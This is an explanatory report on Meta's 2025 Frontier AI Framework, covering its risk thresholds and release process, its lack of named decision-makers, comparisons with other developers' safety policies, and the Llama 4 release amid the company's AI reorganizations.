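# Meta's 2025 AI reorganizations and responsibility for its Frontier AI Framework

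## Meta's AI teams before 2025 and what owning a safety framework means

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a large developer of artificial intelligence, best known for its Llama family of language models. In February 2025 it published the Frontier AI Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Over the next nine months Meta reorganized its AI work several times, created a division for it called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and cut about 600 AI jobs. In April 2026 it rewrote the policy, renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and for the first time named the offices responsible for it.

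A policy like the Frontier AI Framework needs people to test new models and people with the authority to refuse their release. When a company reorganizes its staff, someone must still hold those jobs. This section therefore begins with who was responsible for what at Meta before the 2025 reorganizations.

### Research, Llama and the products

Meta's long-standing AI research laboratory is Fundamental AI Research, or FAIR. Yann LeCun helped found it in 2013 as Facebook AI Research. He stepped down as director in 2018 but stayed on as Meta's chief AI scientist, according to an Associated Press article that Fortune ran in April 2025. Joelle Pineau, also a computer science professor at McGill University, took charge of the laboratory in 2023. She still ran it when the framework came out, but announced her departure in April 2025.

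By then FAIR's reporting line had already changed more than once. In 2022 Meta placed it under Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, just as Jerome Pesenti, the vice president of AI since 2018, was leaving, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In January 2024 Meta decided that Pineau and LeCun would report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, instead of Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring*.

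Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised in January 2024 that FAIR and the company's generative AI group would come "closer together". The press described the change as a merger. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, wrote that Meta was merging two of its advanced AI efforts, and PYMNTS wrote of a single group. Zuckerberg's wording fits later events better, because FAIR was still a separate unit in May 2025, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported.

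Meta's generative AI group made the company's leading models. FAIR built the first Llama, released in February 2023. The generative AI group built Llama 2 later that year and every Llama after it up to Llama 4, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, which calls the group a product organization. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg is the latest billionaire* likewise described it in January 2024 as a team working only on generative AI for the users of Meta's apps. A job lost at FAIR in 2025 was therefore not necessarily a job lost on Llama or its safety testing.

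The evidence on who ran the generative AI group in January 2025 is weaker. In a May 2025 memo seen by Axios, Cox assigned the Llama models to a unit under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. He assigned the products to a second team: the Meta AI assistant, AI Studio, and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. This suggests that Cox already oversaw both the models and the products. Al-Dahle is the most likely head of the earlier group, but the memo is direct evidence only for May. If Cox also oversaw both in January, a single product executive below Zuckerberg was in charge of research, Llama and the products.

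### Open-weight release

Meta released Llama as an open-weight model, which means it published the model's weights so that others could download, run and modify the model. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a language model predicts text well, and the model consists mostly of them. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model remotely. Meta usually called its approach "open source", which is a looser use of that term, since a release of weights need not include the training data.

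Releasing a model's weights limits what Meta can do about safety problems afterwards. If the model runs only on Meta's servers, the company can add a filter when users find a way around the safeguards, block an abusive account, or shut the model down. It can do none of this to copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. Those copies will still work even if Meta takes down its download page, changes the licence for the next version, or publishes a better model.

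The safeguards inside the model don't reliably survive either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further to undo this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and pointed out that tests that include such further training are especially relevant where users can do the same.

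So whoever approves the release of a model's weights cannot withdraw it later, as they could with a chatbot. The company has to finish any testing it means to rely on before the release.

### What Meta promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the opening of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Meta among them, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Each company agreed to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. That deadline probably explains when Meta published its framework.

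*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, centers on thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Meta promised to set these thresholds, explain how it had arrived at them, give specific examples, and check whether a model had crossed one or was getting close. It could define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had breached them. Meta also promised to continue developing or deploying a model only if the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme case to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

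In the sixth commitment, the companies agreed to keep to the first five, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so", and to review their internal governance continuously. The wording is loose enough that a company could satisfy it with an internal chart that no outsider ever sees. In the seventh, however, the companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they implement the other six, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

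On a fair reading, Meta had promised in 2024 to give these jobs to particular people and to tell the public something about how it had done so, but not to publish names. The text doesn't mention reorganizations. The closest it comes is a promise of continuous review, which would be worth little if it skipped a year in which the company rebuilt its AI division. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, didn't address any of this in his statement for the UK government announcement. He focused on Llama 3, safety tools for outside developers and the case for open access.

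### Approving, assessing and checking

Owning a safety framework can mean three different jobs, though people use "owner" loosely for anyone named beside a policy. Approval is the authority to release a model or hold it back. Execution is deciding which threats to test for, running the tests, and writing up how much risk remains. Oversight is checking, independently of both, that the assessors did their work properly and that the approver followed the rules.

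The jobs require different people. Assessors need technical skill and must work closely with the model. An approver needs enough seniority to withstand the consequences of a delay, which can be severe when a competitor is about to release something. A checker needs independence, which is limited if their promotion depends on the approver.

OpenAI's policy, as METR quoted it in March 2025, divided responsibility most clearly. A Preparedness team did the research and monitoring, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, which the board of directors could overrule. The policy also provided for qualified outside auditors to check the evaluations.

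Arrangements varied at other companies. At Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, the chief executive had delegated the final decision to the chief scientist, but this covered only approval. Microsoft gave the decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, and placed its framework under independent internal audit and board oversight. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer to ensure that its policy was well designed and carried out. It also planned an outside review about once a year, which would check whether the company had followed its own procedures but not whether the results were good. Meta's first framework left approval to an unnamed "leadership team".

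Evidence about one of these jobs may not apply to the others. A report of layoffs on a safety team is evidence about execution, but the same people may still hold the power to approve. When an executive gets a new title, approval may move from one person to another while the same engineers keep running the same tests. A company can also publicly name an approver and an assessor without having anyone check either one's work.

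### Why hazardous industries review a reorganization first

Industries in which a mistake can kill many people have learned to examine a reorganization before making it, as they would a change of equipment. Their practice is a standard for assessing Meta's reorganizations, not evidence that Meta failed or lost track of any duty. The British case that best shows the danger of reorganizing is the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which the UK government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

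Eight years of reorganization at the Ministry of Defence were part of the explanation. Haddon-Cave (2009) went through the changes post by post in the review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. In 2000 the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, whose holder had overall responsibility for assuring that every fleet was airworthy and personally chaired searching reviews of each aircraft type. The reviews then stopped. In 2002 the ministry folded the RAF's flight safety inspectorate into a new joint centre, and the RAF ran down its own safety staffs, presumably believing that the centre would continue the inspectorate's work. The centre did not, and it could not audit below headquarters level. That same year a consultancy warned that the ministry was blurring the line between making equipment safe and confirming that it was safe; some people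 took "assurance" in the phrase "independent safety assurance" to mean advice, and others took it to mean audit. Haddon-Cave concluded that risk had become an orphan, "with everyone involved but no-one responsible". He counted the organizational failures as a significant cause of the loss, alongside serious failures by individuals in the aircraft's safety assessment.

In 2003 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a method for avoiding this kind of problem. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* describes a 1992 fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, which killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel. After a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders under an overworked manager had organized the job. Under HSE's method, a company planning a change first lists everyone affected and all their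 tasks, including occasional ones such as a role in an emergency. It then maps each task to the new structure to find any that nobody has been assigned. HSE advises larger organizations, which change almost constantly, to keep a standing register of who holds which safety duty. It also recommends that independent experts challenge the plan, because managers find it hard to be objective during a reorganization, and that the company conduct a further review afterwards, since the damage may take six months or a year to show. Nuclear operators were legally required to keep such a register and to get the regulator's agreement before making the most significant changes. The guidance covers oil, gas, chemicals, railways and nuclear sites and places no duty on a software company, but the mapping is easy to apply elsewhere. For Meta it would mean writing down, before each move, who approved models,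 who tested them and who checked, and then finding a holder for each of those duties in the new structure.

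## February 2025, a framework with no named decision-maker

Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, a week before the summit in France that the Seoul companies had accepted as their deadline. Until then Meta had no such policy. It had begun testing for dangerous capabilities with Llama 3 in 2024, including help with chemical and biological weapons, but had made no commitments based on the results, according to *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, an online post comparing several companies. In the framework, Meta promised to withhold some models and to stop developing others. Deciding which models these are takes a lot of judgement, so it matters who decides.

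### Which models and which harms

The Frontier AI Framework gives two inconsistent descriptions of its scope. The introduction covers forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but the appendix, which defines the framework's terms, covers only models that "exceed" them. If a new Llama only matched the best model from OpenAI or Google, Meta would have to assess it under the introduction's wording but not under the appendix's.

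The introduction is probably the better guide to what Meta intended. Its procedure begins by comparing a planned model with similar existing ones, which would be odd if Meta meant to assess only record-breaking models. But neither passage settles whose models set the standard or when to make the comparison, and Meta didn't assign anyone to decide. For a company trying to catch up with its competitors, the answers could determine whether the framework applies to a model.

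Meta also restricted the kinds of harm it would consider, using four criteria that a risk had to meet together:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a chain of causes leading to the outcome, and can describe at least one threat scenario along it that testers could simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: with existing tools, nobody can already bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost.
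- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The criteria limit Meta to risks it can test for, which was their stated purpose. They also exclude any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate, because it would fail the first criterion. A harm that built up slowly enough for governments to respond would fail the last, however large it eventually became.

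Six outcomes met the criteria, three of them in cybersecurity. In one, a model breaks into a well-defended company's network, carrying out every step without human help. In another, it finds unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software and exploits them before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from automated versions of scams in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust.

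The other three concern chemical and biological weapons. Meta wanted to prevent known medium-impact weapons from spreading to people of low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons from spreading to highly skilled groups. It also wanted to prevent skilled groups from developing biological weapons with new capabilities.

Meta wrote one or two threat scenarios for each outcome, eight in all. Each scenario describes an essential part of the route to the outcome and gives examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need. For the attack on a company, the example is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges (hacking exercises on purpose-built systems) as well as a professional could. Meta did not publish the detailed steps of the scenarios because it was still working out how to balance transparency against security.

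All of this concerns people misusing a model. Three days later, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a response, *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), criticizing Meta for neglecting the catastrophic risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Six of the twelve company policies that METR compared in March 2025 treated automated AI research as a risk to test for, while Meta mentioned it only as something that might enhance a model's other capabilities.

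### From planning to a release decision

Meta's process has three stages. In the first, "anticipate", staff describe the model they plan to build: its expected capabilities, its intended uses and benefits, the computing power it will need, and whether it will handle images or sound as well as text. They compare it with existing models from Meta and other companies to find a "reference class" of similar ones. The reference class is the baseline for judging the model during training, and a model that departs from expectations gets further tests.

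If Meta expects a model to go significantly beyond the current frontier, it first holds a threat-modelling exercise. Experts, including outside experts where relevant, work out how different attackers might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and design a test for each new scenario they find. Meta also promised to hold these exercises periodically but didn't specify an interval.

The second stage, "evaluate and mitigate", starts with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Testers check whether it has the enabling capabilities for any of the scenarios. Meta called this an "absence validation test" because it aims to rule out danger. If the capabilities are missing or too weak, training continues. If they are all present, testers check whether the model would let someone carry out the scenario itself. They give it the software tools a particular attacker might use, and may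 consider obstacles outside the model, such as the need for access to a laboratory. Meta typically repeats the tests as training nears its end or finishes.

The Frontier AI Framework has no fixed set of tests and no numerical pass mark. Meta said the science of evaluation was too immature for either, so experts would deliberate about whether a capability was strong enough to matter.

Meta gave four examples of mitigations it might apply: fine-tuning (further training, for instance to make a model refuse dangerous requests), filtering out misuse, blocking users who are on sanctions lists or in certain locations, and releasing a model in stages. Most of these work best while Meta controls access, so they offer little protection once it has published a model's weights.

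In the last stage, "decide", Meta assesses the residual risk. The relevant research or product teams review this assessment, joined by reviewers from several disciplines "as needed". A "leadership team" then requests more testing or information, requires further mitigations, or approves the model for release. The framework doesn't list outright refusal as an option, although its thresholds sometimes require it. Presumably a model the team won't approve keeps going through testing and mitigation.

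### The three thresholds

The assessment places a model at one of three levels of risk.

| Threshold | Finding | Consequence | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | It provides significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
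| Moderate | It would not provide significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model reaches the critical threshold if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Because the test depends on what would happen without the model, a model can fall short of the threshold either because it is too weak to carry out the scenario or because an equally capable model exists elsewhere.

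Uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task. Researchers can measure it by comparing participants who use the model with a control group that has only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Meta called uplift significant when the model "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks" that a catastrophe requires, which is close to circular. In a footnote, it acknowledged that evaluators could not yet give a definitive figure.

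Including existing AI models in the comparison makes the standard looser over time. Each time any company releases a more capable model, the control group gets better tools, and the next Meta model adds less to what people can already do. The Anthropic policy that METR quoted in March 2025 used a fixed baseline for biological and similar weapons, comparing Anthropic's models with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI later chose the tools available in 2021, according to METR's December update. One argument for Meta's version is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can download an equivalent. But if several developers reason this way, together they could raise the danger in small steps, even if each correctly finds that its own model adds little.

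The high threshold is also ambiguous. Meta wrote that it would not release a high-risk model "externally", but it classed use within its own products as "closed deployment". On that wording alone, such a model might still power the assistant in WhatsApp. The rule limiting access to a core research team seems to forbid this, and it is safer to read the framework that way.

### One model, three results

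Suppose Meta is training a model called Alder and plans to publish its weights. Staff expect it to write code about as well as the best available models, so those become its reference class. An early checkpoint does poorly at capture-the-flag challenges, and training continues. A later one solves them as well as a professional. The testers then build a fully patched, well-defended imitation of a company network, give Alder the tools a criminal would have, and see how far it gets.

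In one version of the story, people who use Alder to attack the network do no better than people using existing models. Alder is at the moderate threshold, and the leadership team can approve its release.

In another, Alder makes attackers much faster at finding weak points and moving from machine to machine, but neither they nor the model can complete the attack. That is significant uplift, so Alder reaches the high threshold and Meta cannot release it. Since refusal training might not survive the release of the weights, Meta might decide to keep them and offer Alder through its own servers, with filters. The assessors would then have to judge whether this reduced the risk to moderate.

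Now suppose Alder completes the whole attack for far less than criminals charge on the black market, and no other model can. If Meta cannot mitigate this, Alder is at the critical threshold. Meta pauses development and convenes experts to look for any remaining barrier between the scenario and the catastrophe. They might find, for example, that an attacker would still have to disable backups stored offline. Meta would then add that step to the framework as a new scenario and test Alder again. If Alder failed at the new step, it could move down to high. If the experts found no remaining barrier, development would stay paused until Meta found adequate mitigations.

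That procedure has a sensible purpose, since a scenario covers only part of the route to a catastrophe. But it also lets Meta lower a model's rating by revising the rules while it is assessing that model, and Meta didn't specify who approves a revision. According to the policies METR quoted, Anthropic's board of directors had to approve changes to Anthropic's policy, and Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviewed changes to Microsoft's.

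### Why Meta started from outcomes

Many other developers defined their thresholds by capability, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Meta's outcome-based approach was less common, but the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described such thresholds as an emerging alternative. It noted that capability thresholds alone can miss how people would use a system after its release. In May, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) added that outcome-based thresholds tie a model more directly to the harm it might cause. It also found that the biological thresholds in published frameworks were mostly slight variations on one another, so the difference in approach may matter less than the names suggest.

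Meta gave several reasons for starting from outcomes. The same capability can serve good and bad ends, and a model with strong biology capabilities is useful to far more people than would ever misuse it. Capabilities also change quickly, while the catastrophes people want to prevent stay much the same. Finally, the approach would let Meta concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of theoretical ones.

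Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), also called open-sourcing AI "essential for cementing America's position" in technology, economic growth and national security, and argued that publishing models makes them safer because outsiders can assess them independently. In the framework, Meta promised to weigh benefits as well as risks for any model below the critical threshold. It conceded that both are hard to quantify and that someone has to judge, for instance, how much an economic gain matters to society.

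Since Meta had ruled out releasing a high-risk model, benefits should affect a release decision only once a model has been rated moderate risk. In practice, they could also influence the rating. The framework does not define "significant" uplift numerically, and an executive impressed by a model's benefits may find it easier to conclude that its uplift is not significant. To keep the two judgements separate, Meta would need one person to rate the risk and another to weigh the benefits, which it did not promise to do.

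### Early criticism of the thresholds

The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling it refreshing after the company's long publicity campaign for open-source AI. It also asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether Meta's model would still count if another model could also carry out the scenario, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon.

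Meta's appendix partly clarifies when a model counts as critical. If another available model makes a scenario possible, the scenario would occur without "this particular model", so Meta's model would not be critical. What human experts can already do matters less, because the scenarios specify who the attackers are. A small cell of unskilled people might not be able to make a weapon without the model, even if specialists could.

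The wording also undermines one of Meta's arguments. Meta argued that if its model does not uniquely enable a scenario, the model cannot be used to bring about the catastrophe, because an essential step "is still a barrier". That is true if the model is too weak to perform the step, but not if both Meta's model and a competitor's can perform it, because then the step is no longer a barrier. Meta's criterion of including only outcomes that existing tools cannot produce does not solve this problem, because Meta applies it when it draws up the list, and other companies keep releasing models afterwards. In April 2026 Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute".

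The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have "all" of the enabling capabilities to cross a threshold, so a model that helped with a single important step would not cross it. This isn't quite right, because having all the capabilities triggers the deeper tests, while the high threshold itself requires only significant uplift. But a model that lacks one capability might never get the tests that would reveal how much it helps with the others. Someone could still decide to run those tests because of the reference class.

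The line between high risk, which only prevents release, and critical risk, which stops development, is also hard to draw. If a model makes an already possible but expensive crime cheaper, assessors could rate the risk high because the model provides uplift. If the saving is large enough, they could also defend a critical rating, because Meta defined its cyber scenarios partly by price, as attacks costing "significantly less" than black-market services. The model would then have enabled a scenario that nobody could previously carry out at that price. The distinction still works where a model helps with some steps but the whole scenario stays out of reach.

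A model is also critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta can change what it proposes. If a model is too dangerous to publish, Meta might still be able to manage the risk by limiting the model to a few trusted partners or to internal use, and the model would then no longer be critical. Narrowing the deployment may well be the right response to a dangerous model, but this option makes the order to stop development much harder to trigger than the table suggests.

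### Who decides

Meta described the people who would make these judgements in general terms. A "centralized review process" would ensure that "senior decision-makers" were involved throughout development and release, though findings only "might" prompt a discussion in that process. "Company leaders from multiple disciplines" would take part in the risk assessment, and the "leadership team" would approve releases. In the footnote about uplift, "senior-level decision-makers" would approve the final assessment "through our AI Risk process". Meta referred to whoever would stop development only as "we".

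The footnote matters because significant uplift separates a high-risk model from a moderate one, so whoever approves the uplift assessment largely determines whether Meta may release the model. Meta did not explain whether these "senior-level decision-makers" are also the leadership team. If they are, one group approves both the risk assessment and the release that depends on it. Otherwise, Meta had a useful separation of duties that it didn't describe.

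The Frontier AI Framework assigns no duty to a named person, committee or office. It mentions Meta's FAIR laboratory only in describing the company's history of publishing AI research, alongside unnamed "product teams". Reviewers of the residual risk include the research or product teams concerned, who could well have built the model, and multidisciplinary reviewers join only "as needed". Meta involved outside experts where it thought this appropriate, but gave nobody the job of checking afterwards whether staff had followed the process.

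Some other developers were more specific in early 2025. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, created a Frontier AI Governance Board and listed its members by office: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. The board's duties included investigating reports that staff had broken the policy. Anthropic's staff had to write a report arguing that a model was safely below the relevant thresholds and send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

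Amazon is a closer comparison. If a model crossed one of Amazon's thresholds, the testers had to report this to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the team developing the model. But the power to approve mitigations belonged to "senior leadership", a phrase no more precise than Meta's. Even so, an outsider could later ask three identifiable officers whether they had received the report, while Meta's framework identified nobody comparable.

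METR nevertheless listed accountability as present in Meta's policy, as it did for nine of the other eleven companies. It defined accountability as "intentions to implement" internal and external oversight that would encourage a company to carry out its policy well. Defining who is responsible might count towards this but was not required. As evidence, METR quoted Meta's passages about multidisciplinary engagement and the leadership team. These do describe an internal review that ends in a decision by senior people. METR also cautioned that a company might cover governance in separate policies.

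METR listed the elements that the policies had in common without grading their content. By December it counted accountability as present in all twelve policies, so the category no longer distinguished between them. The entries also involve some judgement. In March, METR left Meta off its list of policies with rules on the timing of evaluations, but it included Meta in December, even though Meta had apparently not issued a new version of its framework.

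*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a better measure of how specific Meta had been. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta got 15% for governance, against a median of 20% and a top score of 49% for Anthropic. Meta got 10% for clearly defined risk owners, because its framework "does not list designated risk owners", and zero for board oversight, internal audit and an executive risk officer.

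Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its rules on when to release a model, tied for the second-highest score on the decision-making criterion, but noted that it could have added more detail about who makes the decision. Version 1.1 is indeed much clearer about what should happen at each threshold than about who makes it happen. Meta was not unusual in this, as seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk owners. Cohere, which had publicly delegated release decisions to its chief scientist, came last on governance overall with 7%. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so Meta may have had a precise internal list of who approved what.

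Leaving the leadership team unnamed keeps the policy from going out of date whenever an executive leaves. Naming an office, as G42 did, achieves nearly the same thing, because the duty passes to the next holder. It also makes some reorganizations visible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, so Anthropic could not abolish the post without amending or breaking the policy. Meta could replace everyone on its leadership team, or split the team's work between two divisions, without making any sentence of version 1.1 inaccurate.

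## April to August 2025, from Llama 4 to Superintelligence Labs

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, two months after it published the Frontier AI Framework. Llama 4 was its first major model since then, and gave outsiders their first chance to see how Meta would report a decision made under its own rules. By late August, Meta had reorganized its AI teams three times, and all of them had different leaders.

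### Llama 4 and the benchmark dispute

Meta published the weights of two models, Scout and the larger Maverick. It also previewed Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. According to Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several math and science tests.

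Maverick also ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its score of 1417 put it just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, and people could not download it. LMArena changed its policies and complained that Meta should have made this clearer, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta had not explicitly broken the old rules, and it had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The version that Meta had released ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when LMArena later scored it, according to Wiggers in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

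Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduced an anonymous post that made a more serious accusation. The poster claimed to have resigned after company leaders suggested mixing benchmark test questions into the training data, which would have made Llama 4 look better than it was. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to software implementations that still needed work.

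The author had also heard that Meta's "VP of AI" resigned for the same reason. The author may have meant Joelle Pineau, the vice president for AI research, who had just announced her departure. But this was hearsay, and Pineau gave a different reason for leaving. She also ran FAIR, while the generative AI group built Llama 4.

The dispute matters for the Frontier AI Framework because the policy covers only models that compare well enough with the best available. Someone at Meta had to make that comparison, and benchmark results were the obvious evidence. A company has reason to rate its model highly for publicity, but lower to avoid extra safety work.

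### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4's risks

In the framework, Meta had promised to keep sharing relevant information about how it evaluates its models, for example in model cards, the technical descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. Neither Llama 4's model card, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), nor the release announcement mentioned the framework, assigned Llama 4 to a risk threshold, or identified who had approved the release.

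Some of the testing nevertheless looks like the framework's procedure. For cyberattacks, Meta held threat-modelling exercises to identify which capabilities would automate an attack or make human attackers faster and more skilled. It then built challenges to test for those capabilities and ran them on Llama 4 and on "peer models", which resembles the framework's comparison with a reference class. Meta also used the framework's term "threat scenario". It concluded that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

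That conclusion rules out the critical threshold but not the high one, since a model that cannot enable a catastrophe may still give attackers significant uplift. Releasing a model that reached the high threshold would have broken Meta's own rule, so if Meta applied the framework, it presumably judged the uplift insignificant too, although it did not publish that judgement.

Meta disclosed less about chemical and biological weapons. Experts designed tests of how much Llama 4 might help someone attack people with such weapons, and Meta did further red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model, but it published no results from either. Llama 4 did much better than its predecessors on science questions. Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the earlier models in Meta's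 comparison. The framework gave graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry as an example of an enabling capability. A good score on written questions does not show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work, but it makes the missing results more important, because those tests might show whether it could.

The third "critical risk" in the card was child safety, which is outside the framework's six catastrophic outcomes. This suggests that Meta did not organize the card around the framework, though some of the same staff and tests may have served both. The announcement's section on safeguards gave figures only for political bias. For instance, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

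Meta also left part of the safety work to developers. It told them to test their own applications before deploying them, and offered optional tools such as Llama Guard, a model that checks another model's inputs and outputs. This is normal for an open-weight release and makes sense for problems that depend on the application. But a developer building a customer service chatbot cannot stop someone else from downloading Llama 4 to plan an attack, which only Meta could have prevented, by withholding the weights.

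The *Meta Transparency Report*, an outside assessment of these disclosures by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Meta a point for publishing risk thresholds but none for publishing the results of its risk evaluations. The answer recorded for Meta on evaluation results was the framework's own passage about residual risk and the "leadership team". That answer is the closest thing to a public statement that the framework's process covered Llama 4. The assessors objected that Meta had described a process without disclosing what it found.

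Meta also scored zero on disclosing how it organized the staff who built the model, which outsiders had evaluated it before release, and whether any review body had examined it. It could have earned the last two points by stating that there were no such evaluators and no such body. Those zeros therefore show only that Meta hadn't told the public whether anyone had checked Llama 4.

### Whether the framework covered Llama 4

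Meta may have left the framework out of the model card because it thought Llama 4 was out of scope. The framework's introduction and appendix differ on whether a model must exceed the most advanced models to be covered or only match them. Scout and Maverick did not exceed them. Even a specially tuned version of Maverick came second on LMArena, and the released version did much worse.

It is less clear that they failed to match them. Meta advertised Maverick as better than GPT-4o and comparable to a new version of DeepSeek v3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on reasoning and coding. If accurate, these claims would put Maverick at least close to the introduction's standard. But Meta mostly compared it with models in its own class and considered Behemoth considerably stronger. LMArena rankings are also weak evidence, because people there vote for the answers they like, and a model with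 an unappealing style might still be good at finding software vulnerabilities. On balance, Scout and Maverick were probably outside the framework. Mark Zuckerberg seemed to agree that Meta was behind when he wrote in June that its next generation of models should "get to the frontier in the next year or so".

If Meta's figures were right, Behemoth equalled or beat several of the best models from other companies, at least among those that answer without reasoning at length first. Meta had committed to assessing frontier models from the planning stage and testing them during training, so it could not wait until Behemoth was ready for release. It did not disclose whether it had done this assessment and testing.

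Testing the smaller models would not have shown what Behemoth itself could do. Meta had trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, so some of Behemoth's abilities passed to a model that anyone could download, but tests on Maverick could show only what Maverick had learned.

Meta most likely ran tests resembling those in the framework without publicly deciding whether the framework applied. It is also unknown who approved the release. Al-Dahle's group built Llama 4 and he defended it in public, but neither fact shows that the final decision was his.

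### Pineau's departure and the May split

Pineau announced on 1 April that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years at Meta. She wrote that it was time to make room for others as the company prepared for "its next chapter". Fortune reported that she did not name a successor. By August, Rob Fergus was leading FAIR as Director of AI Research, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

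Pineau was plausibly a member of the framework's leadership team, judging from her seniority as head of FAIR, Meta's main research laboratory, when the policy came out. She may have had little part in decisions about Llama, because FAIR no longer made it by then.

On 27 May Chris Cox, the chief product officer, divided the generative AI group into an AI Products team under Connor Hayes and an AGI Foundations unit under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. AGI Foundations got the Llama models. FAIR stayed separate, but one multimedia team moved from it to AGI Foundations. Cox said he wanted to give each organization "more ownership" while keeping the dependencies between teams few and explicit. Meta hoped that smaller teams would develop products faster, according to Axios, and no executives left as part of the change.

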